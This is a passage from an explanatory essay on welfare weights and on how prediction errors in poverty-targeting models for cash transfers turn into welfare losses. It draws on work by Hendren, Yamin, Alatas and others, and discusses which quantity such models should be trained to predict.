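with incomes adjusted for household size. Where redistribution is an aim of the policy or a large side effect, analysts must estimate the effects on people's welfare, and they must show any weighted result next to the unweighted one. A group on half the median income gets a weight of 2.46, compared with 2 under the logarithm. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method that the department has developed for using such weights in transport projects.

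Weighting a group at its median income makes the weight too low when incomes within the group differ a lot. If half a group lives on 500 dollars and half on 1,500, the log weight at the midpoint is 1/1,000, but the average of the two weights is a third higher. Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of an income bracket, then averaging the result with the weight at the midpoint. This method fails in a bracket that starts at zero unless the analyst has set a cap or a floor.

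The Treasury has also used an elasticity to compare people who live at different times. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2 percent a year, so people in the future will be richer and a pound will be worth less to them. It sets the elasticity at 1, which corresponds to log utility, so a pound loses 2 percent of its value each year for this reason alone. With an elasticity of 1.3, it would lose 2.6 percent. The Treasury's guidance from the same month used a steeper curve to compare rich and poor people.

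The Treasury commissioned the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to review its discount rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) put the likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended ending this mismatch by using 1.25 for both purposes. The government has since cut the main discount rate from 3.5 percent to the 3 percent they recommended, according to the University of York (2026).

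Within Britain, the difference between 1.25 and 1.3 hardly matters. A group on half the median income has a weight of 2.38 at 1.25 and 2.46 at 1.3. The income gaps are much larger for aid. Someone who lives on a fiftieth of the British median has a weight of 50 under the logarithm, 133 at 1.25 and 162 at 1.3.

In the United States, official support for weighting lasted little more than a year. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to benefit-cost analysis, in November 2023. According to Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, the revision encouraged but did not require agencies to weight benefits and costs by the marginal utility of income. The circular suggested an elasticity of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from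 March 2024 until February 2025, when the office rescinded it and restored the 2003 version, which does not call for weights. Acland worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends where to donate, has long used the logarithm to value income gains. Its unit is a doubling of one person's consumption for one year. The number of doublings a transfer provides is the gain in log consumption divided by ln 2. A payment of 1,000 dollars, spent within a year, is worth one doubling to someone who otherwise consumes 1,000 dollars a year, 0.14 doublings to someone on 10,000 and 0.014 to someone on 100,000. The logarithm doesn't determine how many doublings a life is worth, so GiveWell makes a separate judgement about that to compare income gains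 with lives saved.

### Should taxes do the redistributing?

Many economists accept that a dollar does more for the poor but still object to weighting dollars by income. They think governments should choose roads, regulations and other projects by adding up unweighted dollars, and help the poor through taxes and benefits, which can move money to them at a lower cost.

*Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019) uses American tax returns from 2012 to estimate what it costs the government to make people at each income level one dollar better off through the tax system. Cutting high earners' taxes by a dollar costs only about 65 cents, because lower rates lead them to report more income, and the tax on that income recovers the rest. Giving low earners a dollar through the earned income tax credit, a wage subsidy, costs about $1.15, because some people change how much they earn to collect more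 of it. Hendren uses these costs as welfare weights, which fall from 1.15 at the bottom to 0.65 at the top and cross 1 at an income of about $43,000.

Suppose a project makes poor people 100 dollars better off and rich people 150 dollars worse off. With Hendren's weights, the gain is 115 and the loss is 97.50, so the project passes. If the rich lose 200 dollars instead, the loss is 130 and the project fails. It fails because the government could give the poor 100 dollars through the tax credit at a cost of 115 dollars, and could raise that money by making the rich 177 dollars worse off. The poor would be as well off as under the project, and the rich would be 23 dollars better off.

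A planner who uses log utility and thinks the rich have ten times the income of the poor would approve the project even if it cost the rich 900 dollars. The project may be better than doing nothing, but choosing it is a mistake when the tax system could do the same for 177 dollars. Hendren's weights therefore limit how much a government should pay to help the poor by means other than the tax system, but they do not replace a view about what a dollar is worth to different people.

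The argument works only if the tax change is possible, and it is more convincing if the change actually happens. If the government rejects the project and leaves taxes alone, the poor get nothing. Hemel describes two situations in which plain dollars measure a regulation's effect on welfare at least as well as weighted ones. In the first, the government already redistributes to the point where the benefit of going further would equal the harm from weaker incentives to earn. In the second, Congress changes taxes to cancel each regulation's effect on the distribution of income. Critics of plain dollars find both implausible, but Hemel replies that weighting relies on the opposite extreme, in which Congress never adjusts taxes.

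Hemel also thinks the 2023 circular was inconsistent because it counted the benefit of shifting money to the poor but left out the harm to incentives that such a shift causes, whether through a tax or a regulation. He thinks analysts should count both or neither.

These objections are strongest in a rich country with a tax system that reaches nearly everyone. A donor in London and a family in rural Malawi do not share a tax system, so no change in tax rates could replace the aid. Taxes can also do little to redistribute income within countries such as Indonesia and Peru, where most workers earn too little to pay income tax. In these places a cash programme is the main way to do so, and the planner needs welfare weights to design it.

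Part of Hendren's argument still applies, with cash in place of the tax system. Suppose a charity can deliver 90 dollars to poor families for every 100 it spends. If it spends 100 dollars on a project worth only 80 to the same families, no welfare weight can justify the project, because the weight multiplies the 80 and the 90 equally. A project can do more good than cash only by reaching poorer people than the cash would, or by giving them something worth more than it costs, such as a vaccine they could not have bought themselves.

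## How a prediction error becomes a welfare loss

Once a planner has settled what a dollar is worth at each income, they can measure the welfare loss from a wrong prediction. The loss is the social welfare the planner would reach with perfect information minus the social welfare they reach using the predictions. Predictions affect welfare only through the payments, so even a badly wrong prediction causes no loss if it doesn't change them. How an error changes the payments depends on the rule that sets them.

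### Equal payments to those who look poorest

Suppose a programme pays 100 dollars each to a fixed number of people, starting with the lowest predicted income, and perfect information would put the cutoff at 1,000 dollars. The model predicts an income of 800 dollars for a woman who lives on 300, and 300 dollars for a man who lives on 800. Both still get their 100 dollars, as they would with perfect information, so neither error reduces welfare. Overestimating everyone's income by 500 dollars wouldn't reduce welfare either, because the order of people would stay the same.

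An error matters when it changes who gets the money. The number of payments is fixed, so a poor person who drops off the list makes room for someone else. If the person left out lives on m dollars and the person who takes the place lives on p dollars, then under log utility

loss = ln(1 + 100/m) − ln(1 + 100/p)

When aid goes to the wrong person, the welfare loss is the gain that the person who was missed would have had, minus the gain of the person who was paid. Under log utility, a payment of 100 dollars adds 0.105 to the utility of someone with an income of 900 dollars, 0.087 at 1,100 dollars and 0.405 at 200 dollars. Paying the person on 1,100 instead of the person on 900 therefore loses 0.018. Paying the person on 1,100 instead of the person on 200 loses 0.318, about 17 times as much. Both mistakes consist of one exclusion error and one inclusion error, so they look the same in a count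 of errors.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ and adds a richer person who gets the money by mistake. Utility has different units at each ρ, so the table divides every loss by the value of one more dollar to someone with an income of 1,000 dollars. An entry of 18 means that the mistake loses as much welfare as giving one more dollar to each of 18 people at that income would add.

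| Left out | Paid instead | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,100 | 0 | 18 | 51 |
| 900 | 10,000 | 0 | 95 | 117 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 0 | 318 | 6,878 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 396 | 6,944 |

At ρ = 0, giving the money to the wrong person causes no welfare loss. At ρ = 3, if the payment goes to the person on 1,100 dollars, missing the person on 200 causes 134 times the welfare loss of missing the person on 900.

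The income of the person paid by mistake matters much more when the welfare loss is small than when it is large. Under log utility, if the payment goes to someone on 10,000 dollars instead of someone on 1,100, the loss from missing a person on 900 is five times as large, but the loss from missing a person on 200 is only a quarter larger. Even if the money goes to a millionaire, the loss can't exceed what the payment would have been worth to the person left out. The largest losses therefore come from predicting that a very poor person is above the cutoff, so a planner who wants to avoid large losses should look first at who is missing from the list.

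### Why mistakes near the cutoff are cheap

Two people just on either side of the cutoff have nearly the same income, so a dollar is worth nearly the same to both. Small prediction errors can misclassify only people near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1,000 dollars, an overestimate of a little over 100 dollars excludes someone on 900, but someone on 200 is excluded only if the model overestimates their income by about 800.

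As a result, the loss shrinks faster than the errors do. Suppose there is one person at every dollar of income around the cutoff, and the model overestimates half of their incomes by 100 dollars and underestimates the other half by 100. Payments then miss 50 people who should get one and go to 50 who should not. Each of these 50 swaps lowers the sum of log utilities by 0.009 on average, for a total loss of 0.46. If the errors are 200 dollars instead, there are 100 swaps, and the average loss per swap is 0.019 because the people involved are further apart in income. The total loss is then 1.85, four times as much. Halving the errors from 200 to 100 dollars thus removes three quarters of the loss, but halving them again removes a much smaller amount.

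A model that makes more errors can cause a smaller welfare loss. Five swaps between people on 900 and 1,100 dollars lose a total of 0.092 in log utility, while a single swap between people on 200 and 1,100 dollars loses 0.318, more than three times as much.

It therefore helps to know where on the income scale the mistakes fall. Skoufias and Coady (2002), in *Are the Welfare Losses from Imperfect Targeting Important?*, tested ways of choosing households for a cash programme modelled on Mexico's PROGRESA. They plotted the share of households that each method misclassifies at every level of consumption. The welfare loss is small if this curve has a narrow hump around the poverty line and large if it stays high among the poorest households. The better methods' mistakes clustered around the line, so the losses were much smaller than one would expect from the error rates.

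An experiment in Indonesia had a similar result. For *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to randomly assign 640 villages and neighbourhoods a method of choosing recipients for a small cash payment. Some used a proxy means test, and in others the residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. Judged by consumption, the residents' rankings had an error rate about three percentage points higher than the test's. Most of the extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, and the average marginal utility of the recipients was the same under both methods for every ρ from 1 to 5.

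But mistakes that cause large welfare losses were common in the Indonesian villages too. Alatas and her co-authors split the poor into two halves, and the proxy means test missed 55 percent of the less poor half and 48 percent of the poorer half. Errors in the consumption survey may inflate both figures, but the figures don't suggest that a proxy means test mostly misses people just below the poverty line.

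A regression on a few household traits gives predictions that vary less than actual consumption, so it tends to overestimate the consumption of the poorest households and underestimate that of the richest. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Reaching Poor People*, report that proxy means tests in African countries overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth of households by 50 to 100 percent. In Ethiopia the test classified 95 percent of the poor as non-poor.

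How much harm this does depends on how the programme uses the predictions. If it pays everyone predicted to fall below a fixed line, squeezing the predictions together can put most of the poor above it. If it pays a fixed number of people from the bottom of the list, squeezing does no harm by itself because it keeps everyone in the same order. The harm then comes from the traits putting some very poor households in the wrong place on the list, such as a family that has just lost its earner but still lives in a large house.

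Some evaluations deliberately ignore how poor the missed people are. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure a prediction system by the share of the worst-off group that it finds, and assume that flagging someone outside the group does no harm. Missing the person on 200 dollars therefore counts the same as missing the person on 900. This measure suits a system that selects people for a caseworker to review, because the caseworker can correct a false alarm. It suits cash payments less well, because money paid to the wrong person is lost.

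### Weighting each mistake by income

Economists who study targeting have published a simpler way to price mistakes. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, value the money that households gain or miss by the usual welfare weight, with the poverty line as the reference income:

weight = (poverty line / household's income)^ρ

Their printed equation inverts the ratio of the two incomes, but their text gives poorer households more weight. Skoufias and Coady had used the same weight two decades earlier. Both papers note that changing the reference income multiplies every weight by the same number, so it does not affect comparisons between targeting methods.

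With a poverty line of 1,000 dollars and ρ = 1, the weights are 5 for someone on 200, 1.11 for someone on 900 and 0.91 for someone on 1,100. Multiplying the difference in weights by the 100-dollar payment gives a loss of 20 dollars for the mistake near the cutoff and 409 for the mistake that leaves out the person on 200. The exact losses in the table are 18 and 318. The weights overstate the loss because they are right only for the first dollar, and 100 dollars raises a 200-dollar income by half. At ρ = 3, the larger loss comes to about 12,400 with the weights, instead of 6,878. For payments that are large relative to the recipients' incomes, Hanna and Olken's method of computing utility after the payment is safer.

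### A fixed budget with a varying number of recipients

Some programmes pay everyone whose predicted income is below a line and set the payment size to fit the budget. Dietrich and his co-authors simulate such programmes. An inclusion error in one of them makes everyone's payment smaller but need not push anyone off the list.

Suppose a programme has 1,000 dollars for ten people who each live on 500. With perfect information, it gives them 100 dollars each, and their log incomes rise by 1.823 in total. If the model also classifies two people on 1,100 dollars as poor, twelve people get 83 dollars each and the total gain is 1.688. The loss is 0.136, although the programme has reached every poor person.

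If the model adds nobody but misses one of the ten, the other nine get 111 dollars each, and the loss is only 0.017. The missed person's money goes to nine people who are just as poor, so it does almost as much good as before. In the previous case, 167 dollars went to people for whom a dollar is worth less than half as much.

An exclusion error can thus be the less harmful kind of mistake, contrary to the usual advice, but only if the person left out is about as poor as the people who stay in. If the missed person lives on 200 dollars and the other nine on 500, the loss is 0.240, the largest of the three. Transfer size can therefore matter more than accuracy when planners compare models. In one of the two countries Dietrich and his co-authors studied, the slightly more accurate model led to a larger welfare loss, mainly because of transfer size.

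### Top-ups to a common level

With perfect information, the best way to spend a budget is to raise the poorest people to a common income level, c. A planner who applies this rule to predicted incomes pays each person predicted to be below c the difference between c and their predicted income, and pays everyone else nothing. If the model overestimates a recipient's income by e dollars, the payment is e dollars too small and the person ends up with c − e. An underestimate of the same size leaves them with c + e.

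Suppose c is 1,000 dollars and the planner overestimates Ana's income by 400 and underestimates Ben's by 400. The errors cancel in the budget, so total spending is right, but Ana ends up on 600 and Ben on 1,400. The loss is

2 ln 1,000 − ln 600 − ln 1,400 = 0.174

With errors of 100 dollars, they end up with 900 and 1,100 dollars, and the loss is 0.010. When the errors are four times as large, the loss is about 17 times as large.

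The loss depends on the square of the error because the first dollars that move from Ana to Ben do almost no harm. Both should be on 1,000 dollars, where a dollar is worth the same to either of them. Ana's loss of utility can be written as a series:

ln c − ln(c − e) = e/c + e²/(2c²) + e³/(3c³) + …

Ben's change is the same series with −e in place of e. The terms e/c cancel between them, since they stand for money that one person loses and the other gains. This leaves about

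e²/(2c²) per person

For errors of 100 dollars, the formula gives a loss of 0.005 per person, or 0.010 for the pair, which matches the exact figure. For errors of 400 dollars, it gives 0.160 for the pair, while the exact figure is 0.174.

The errors need not average zero for the formula to work. If the model overestimates every recipient's income by 200 dollars, the planner has money left over and raises c until the budget is spent, which restores the right payments. The welfare loss depends on how far each recipient's error is from the average error among recipients. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, makes the same point and also shows that top-ups are vulnerable to prediction noise, because a recipient who is predicted to be a dollar poorer than another gets a dollar more even if the difference isn't real.

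### Overestimates cost more than underestimates

To compare the two kinds of error, we can value each dollar at 1/c, the utility an extra dollar adds under the perfect plan. When the planner overestimates Ana's income by 400 dollars, she loses 0.511 of utility, but the 400 dollars stay in the budget and add 0.400 when spread thinly over many other recipients, so the net loss is 0.111. When the planner underestimates Ben's income by 400 dollars, he gains 0.336, but the extra money he receives would have added 0.400 elsewhere, so the net loss is 0.064. The two losses add up to the 0.174 found above, apart from rounding.

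| Size of error, c = 1,000 | Cost of an overestimate | Cost of an underestimate | e²/(2c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0054 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
| 400 | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| 800 | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.320 |

Whether an error is an overestimate or an underestimate hardly affects the welfare loss when the error is small, but it matters a great deal when the error is large. This is because each further dollar taken from Ana is worth more than the one before, while each further dollar given to Ben is worth less. In the series, the term e³/(3c³) increases the welfare loss from an overestimate and reduces the loss from an underestimate.

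Yamin's measure of loss is symmetric. It is the squared distance between a person's income after the transfer and the poverty line, so being 400 dollars above the line counts as much as being 400 below. He offers it as a way to evaluate a programme rather than as a social welfare function, and argues that overpaying people also does harm, such as causing resentment in the community. Under log utility, an overpayment is inefficient but still does some good.

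### The cost does not depend on how poor the recipient was

The formula e²/(2c²) does not include the person's income before aid. Suppose the planner overestimates two recipients' incomes by 200 dollars each, and one lives on 100 dollars and the other on 700. They should get 900 and 300 dollars but get 700 and 100. Both end up on 800, so the two errors reduce welfare by the same amount. With equal payments of 100 dollars, the value of reaching someone depends heavily on how poor they are. Top-ups remove that dependence because they are meant to bring everyone to the same level, where the last dollar is worth the same to everyone.

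This holds only for people who still receive something. Once the model predicts an income above c, the person receives nothing, so a larger error makes no difference and the welfare loss depends on the person's actual income. Someone who has 900 dollars but is predicted to have 1,300 misses out on only 100 dollars, a welfare loss of 0.005. Someone who has 200 dollars and the same prediction misses out on 800 dollars, a loss of 0.809. Losses from mistakes near the cutoff are therefore even smaller than with equal payments, because someone just below c should get very little.

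The percentage error in a person's predicted income can also be larger for a poorer person before it does much harm. Fischer-Abaigar and his co-authors consider a version of their model in which errors are proportional to income. If incomes are overestimated by 50 percent, a recipient on 200 dollars ends up on 900, a welfare loss of 0.005, while one on 600 ends up on 700, a loss of 0.057. The loss is more than ten times as large for the less poor person because the same percentage error is three times as large in dollars.

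The choice of ρ matters less for top-ups than for equal payments, as long as the errors are small. In the units of the first table, the loss from an error is about ρe²/(2c) dollars, so going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 3 triples it. For the pair of 400-dollar errors, the loss rises from 174 to 644 dollars, somewhat more than the approximation predicts. For the equal payment that goes to the person on 1,100 dollars instead of the person on 200, the same change in ρ multiplies the loss by 22.

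### When equal payments beat top-ups

A programme that pays every recipient the same amount ignores the model's predictions of how poor each one is, which is sometimes an advantage. Suppose Ana lives on 200 dollars and Ben on 600, and the planner has 1,200 to give them. With perfect information, the planner tops both up to 1,000 by giving Ana 800 and Ben 400.

Equal payments of 600 dollars leave Ana with 800 and Ben with 1,200, which loses 0.041. A top-up based on the prediction that both live on 400, the average of their incomes, gives the same result. That prediction overestimates Ana's income by 200 and underestimates Ben's by 200.

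If the model's errors for Ana and Ben are 100 dollars in opposite directions, the welfare loss from top-ups is only 0.010, which is less than the loss from paying them equally. If the model overestimates Ana's income by 400 dollars and underestimates Ben's by 400, it predicts each person's income as the other's. Top-ups then give Ben twice as much as Ana, and the loss is 0.174, four times the loss from equal payments. The two methods lose the same amount when the errors are 200 dollars, half the true difference between their incomes.

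## Choosing recipients and training models when income is uncertain

The calculations above compare predictions with true incomes, but a planner choosing recipients has only the predictions. A single predicted income does not show how wide the range of possible incomes is.

Suppose the planner is sure that Ana lives on 1,000 dollars a year. Ben lives on either 200 or 1,800, with equal chances. His survey answers might match those of many people, half of whom live on 200 and half on 1,800. Both have an expected income of 1,000 dollars, so a planner who ranks people by average predicted income treats them alike. Under log utility, however, an extra dollar adds 1/1,000 to Ana's utility, and on average it adds

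½ × (1/200 + 1/1,800) = 1/360

to Ben's. A small payment is therefore worth about 2.8 times as much to Ben. The number 360 is the harmonic mean of his two possible incomes, which is one divided by the average of 1/y. A dollar for Ben is worth as much as a dollar for someone who surely lives on 360.

Ranking people by average income can send aid to the wrong person. Carla is certain to have an income of 500 dollars, which is below Ben's average. But a payment of 100 dollars would raise her log income by 0.182, compared with an average of 0.230 for Ben.

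The sure income at which a payment would do as much good as it is expected to do for Ben rises with the size of the payment. It is 387 for a payment of 100 dollars and 487 for a payment of 1,000, and it approaches 600, the geometric mean of his possible incomes, as the payment grows. The comparison with Ana also depends on ρ: a small payment is worth the same to both at ρ = 0, but 63 times as much to Ben at ρ = 3.

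Average income still ranks people correctly if everyone's income is uncertain in the same proportion. If each person's true income were equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 times the prediction, every harmonic mean would be 36 percent of the prediction, so the order would not change. Average income can misrank people when some predictions are much less certain than others, as when a salaried teacher and a day labourer have the same predicted income.

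### What to train a model to predict

Most proxy means tests use a regression, which chooses the predictions that minimize the average squared error. For people like Ben, a prediction of 1,000 is always wrong by 800, so the average squared error is 640,000. The planner needs a prediction of 360, but its average squared error is about 1,050,000, so the regression predicts 1,000 instead. Squared error is smallest at the average of the quantity being predicted, and the planner can train the model to predict a different quantity.

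| Quantity the model predicts | Prediction for Ben | Sure income with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logarithm of income | 6.40 | 600 |
| Gain from 100 dollars, ln(1 + 100/y) | 0.230 | 387 |
| 1/income | 0.00278 | 360 |

The model in the Ethiopian simulation by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues predicts the logarithm of consumption. This gives Ben 600 instead of 1,000, which is closer to the right number but still places him behind Carla.

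If all payments are equal, the simplest approach is to train the model on the gain and pay the people with the largest predicted gains. The research survey records incomes, so the planner can calculate each household's gain for any payment size and any ρ. The gain is also a safer target than 1/y when some recorded incomes are implausibly low, because it rises less steeply as income approaches zero.

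Another option is to keep income as the target and weight the errors. If w(y) is the weight on the squared error for someone with income y, the best single prediction for a group of people with the same answers is

average of w(y) × y, divided by the average of w(y)

With w = 1/y, the numerator is 1 and the result is the harmonic mean, which is 360 for Ben. Under log utility, weighting each squared error by the person's welfare weight therefore gives the right number for a small payment. Weighting by 1/y², which means minimizing squared percentage errors, gives 220, which is too low. The match is specific to log utility (ρ = 1). At ρ = 3 the right number is 252, but weighting by 1/y³ gives 202.

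Weights also matter when a model, such as a ten-question scorecard, is too simple to fit everyone. A 20 percent error is 40 dollars for someone on 200 and 2,000 dollars for someone on 10,000, so the richer person's squared error is 2,500 times as large. An unweighted regression on income therefore sacrifices accuracy on poor households to fit rich ones. Weighting by 1/y cuts the factor to 50, and predicting the logarithm of income removes nearly all of it. A planner with a crude scorecard may therefore prefer to predict the logarithm, even though its estimate for Ben is too high.

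### Why the poorest look richer than they are

A prediction is an average over people with similar traits, so it pulls unusual cases toward the middle. If someone on 200 dollars has the same kind of roof and the same number of rooms as people who average 1,000, the model predicts 1,000. In a linear regression this effect has a simple size. Across people with a given true income, the prediction is on average roughly

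average income + R² × (true income − average income)

where R² is the share of the variation in income that the regression explains. With an average income of 1,000 and an R² of 0.5, people who live on 200 get an average prediction of 600, and people who live on 1,800 get 1,400. In the nine African countries that Yamin studied, R² ranged from about 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.48 in Nigeria. With those values, the average prediction for people on 200 would be 905 and 615. About 40 percent of people in the nine countries were poor by his definition, but the regressions placed only 19 to 32 percent below the line.

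The planner needs to know what a dollar is worth on average to people who share a prediction, and a model can estimate this directly if it is trained on the gain. Stretching the income predictions back out would not help, because people with a predicted income of 600 do live on 600 on average. Changing their prediction to 200 would treat a mixed group as if everyone in it were extremely poor.

Some models are also trained with a penalty on complexity, which pulls predictions closer to the average than the data justify. People with a predicted income of 700 may then have an actual average of 600. The planner can detect and correct this with survey households left out of training.

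### Welfare as a training objective

Choosing a target or a set of weights amounts to choosing a social welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should make this choice openly whenever a model affects people. They point out that maximizing accuracy already implies such a function, a sum of utilities in which each correct prediction is worth 1 to the person who receives it and everyone has the same weight. More data and better algorithms raise the number of correct predictions, but accuracy gives no reason to favor correct predictions for one person over another. Rosenfeld and Xu propose multiplying each correct prediction by its value to that person and allowing a planner to add weights. They list the Nash product among the possible welfare functions for the planner.

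One example is a school with money to help some students pass an exam they need for graduation. The school trains a model on past students to predict whom the help will benefit. Maximizing accuracy does not account for who gets the help or how much passing matters to each of them. Some selected students may not take up the help, which wastes places, and others may learn to look like good candidates.

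Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that people can overstate how much a correct prediction is worth to them, because they know more about their own situation than the planner does. They also acknowledge that welfare depends on what a decision causes. Researchers can measure this only by controlling the decisions or by estimating what would have happened otherwise, and most studies simulate people's behaviour instead. Cash aid partly avoids the problem of overstatement because the weights come from a research survey in which nobody gains by lying, although families can still hide possessions such as a refrigerator from the official who later decides their payment.

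Rosenfeld and Xu also consider the objection that research on prediction and policy can proceed separately and be combined later. They doubt that this is enough, because research on fairness in machine learning arose from the need to build social goals into training itself. For cash aid, though, separation works if the model predicts a probability for each possible income. Knowing that Ben has an even chance of 200 or 1,800 dollars is enough to value any payment to him at any ρ. A single number is right only for the welfare function used in training, so the case for building welfare into training is strongest when the model gives one score per household. Estimating all the probabilities takes more data, especially about the very poor, who are rare in surveys and matter most to the result.

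The range of possible incomes matters even more for top-ups. Suppose the planner wants to raise people to a common level of 1,000 dollars. Judged by expected income, neither Ana nor Ben should get anything. But under log utility, the planner should pay Ben until the average of 1/(y + payment) over his two possible incomes falls to 1/1,000, which takes 443 dollars. He ends up with either 643 or 2,243 dollars. No single predicted income would give the right payment at every common level the planner might choose.

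### Trusting noisy predictions less

The uncertainty about Ben would remain even if the research survey covered a million households, because people with the same answers live on different incomes. Yamin studies a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because research surveys are small. A regression on a small survey gives only an estimate of the average income of people with given traits, but the usual way to set top-ups treats every estimate as exact.

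Yamin proves that another rule, using the same predictions and budget, never has a higher expected squared loss than this practice, whatever the true averages are within any fixed range, and sometimes has a lower one. The proof shows that no consistent set of prior beliefs about incomes could justify the usual rule. True averages lie in a limited range, while noisy estimates can be any distance apart, so a planner with reasonable beliefs would discount extreme estimates.

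His alternative uses all the predictions to estimate how the true averages are spread across households. It then moves each estimate toward more plausible values, with larger moves for noisier estimates. For example, suppose the true averages follow a bell curve around 1,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 200, and a household's estimate is 400. If the estimate has a standard error of 100, the best guess is 520. If the standard error is 200, the best guess is 700. With a common level of 900 dollars, the household's payment falls from 500 to 380 in the first case and to 200 in the second, and the planner can use the savings to help more people.

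Yamin tested the method on household surveys from the nine countries. In each of 500 rounds per country, he trained a regression on 500 households and divided a small budget among the rest. Aid based on the adjusted estimates reached 12.3 percent of poor people, compared with 7.0 percent when it was based on the same regression's raw estimates. It also reduced the average poverty gap by the same amount with 6.7 percent less spending. The method also did better on average than a more flexible machine learning model whose predictions the planner used without adjustment.

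Part of the advantage depends on how Yamin measures loss. The usual rule achieved 14.6 percent of the reduction in squared loss that perfect information would allow, and the adjusted estimates achieved 24.5 percent. When he stopped counting income above the poverty line as a loss, the shares were 36.3 and 40.4 percent. The main improvement was that fewer poor people received more than they needed to reach the line. Under log utility such overpayments still do some good, so the smaller advantage is probably the better guide. But the adjusted estimates also reached 19.6 percent of people living on less than half the poverty line, up from 12.1 percent, while closing about the same share of their total gap. Log utility favours splitting money among more people who are equally poor.

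Yamin's measure ignores the problem that Ben illustrates, because with squared loss the ranking of payment plans depends only on each person's expected income and not on the spread around it. When two households have equally low estimates, his method gives less to the one with the noisier estimate, whereas log utility gives more to a household whose possible incomes are further apart. The two adjustments are compatible because a very low, noisy estimate usually understates expected income, while a wider spread makes a dollar worth more at any given expected income. A planner who uses log utility should make both, by correcting the estimate and then averaging the value of the payment over the incomes that remain possible.

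### Deciding where to survey

A planner can also respond to uncertainty by finding out more. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the wealth of African neighbourhoods from daytime and nighttime satellite images. Wealth here is an index from 0 to 100 based on what households own. The data covered about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 countries, and the model explained 75 percent of the variation in wealth, about as much as the best earlier models.

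For each neighbourhood, the model also produced a range that should contain the true index 90 percent of the time. Pettersson and colleagues checked the ranges against surveyed neighbourhoods kept out of training, and widened them enough to reach that rate. The typical range was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average neighbourhood, it runs from places with basic floors and few possessions to places where households own televisions and refrigerators. A planner can therefore be unsure about most individual places even when the model's R² is high.

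Their method for allocating aid sets the ranges so that, on average, the programme misses no more than a chosen share of eligible neighbourhoods. The planner gives nothing to neighbourhoods whose ranges lie entirely above the poverty line, pays those whose ranges lie entirely below it, and surveys the rest. After setting the ranges, the method chooses how readily to pay without a survey, so as to deliver the most aid per eligible recipient.

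Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 countries, with the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods eligible. Surveying every neighbourhood would have used the whole budget and left nothing for aid. For every limit from 0 to 30 percent, their method delivered more aid per eligible recipient than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using standard ranges. The guarantee requires the check sample to resemble the places where the programme operates, so expanding into a new region requires a new survey.

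The method has another weakness under log utility, which they acknowledge. It treats neighbourhoods as either eligible or not, so missing the poorest one counts the same as missing one just below the line. A limit of 5 percent would allow the programme to miss the poorest 5 percent of eligible neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues suggest replacing eligibility with a measure of how severe poverty is, which would direct surveys to the places where the results are most useful.

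Suppose the planner has 100 dollars to give to either Ben or Carla. Without more information, the planner should give it to Ben, for an expected gain of 0.230. A 13-dollar survey that revealed Ben's income would be worth its price, because the planner could then give the remaining 87 dollars to Ben if he lives on 200 and to Carla if he lives on 1,800, raising the expected gain to 0.261. If Ben's possible incomes were instead 400 and 600, the same survey would not be worth its price, because it would lower the expected gain from 0.189 to 0.179.

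### Better predictions or more payments

Several theoretical papers conclude that better predictions often add little. A 2025 study by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues on finding the worst-off compares screening one percentage point more of the population with raising the model's R² by one percentage point. If incomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, the extra screening finds at least as many of the worst-off, provided that R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up 3 to 50 percent of the population, and the programme can screen no more people than that group contains. The same holds for the skewed, log-normal curve that incomes often follow. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in income, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Money is still better spent on prediction if,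 for example, a point of screening capacity finds twice as many people as a point of R² but costs three times as much.

They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed. Its R² was only 0.15. The agency would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers to reach three quarters of the 15 percent who would be out of work longest. Replacing the model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lowered the share of worst-off people found by only 1 to 8 percent.

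Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, ask whether a planner needs predictions about individuals. The alternative is to choose whole schools or neighbourhoods by their average and let local staff leave out anyone who is obviously well off. In their model, choosing whole places does better when places differ a lot or the budget is small, even if individual predictions are perfect, as long as those predictions cost money. In one illustration, prediction used up a fifth of the budget. Choosing whole districts did better in eight school districts around Los Angeles, where family incomes differ greatly between districts, but individual prediction did better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

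The way these papers define success makes accuracy less valuable. In the main model of Shirali and colleagues, help raises everyone's welfare by the same amount unless they are near the top. Prediction therefore only has to screen out the well-off, and giving money to someone on 900 dollars does as much good as giving it to someone on 200. They extend the model to gains that vary with welfare, which they say favours individual prediction, but they limit how quickly the gain can change. Under log utility, the gain from a payment of 100 dollars falls 18 times as fast with rising income around 200 dollars as around 1,000. A limit loose enough to allow for the poorest households would weaken the case for choosing whole neighbourhoods.

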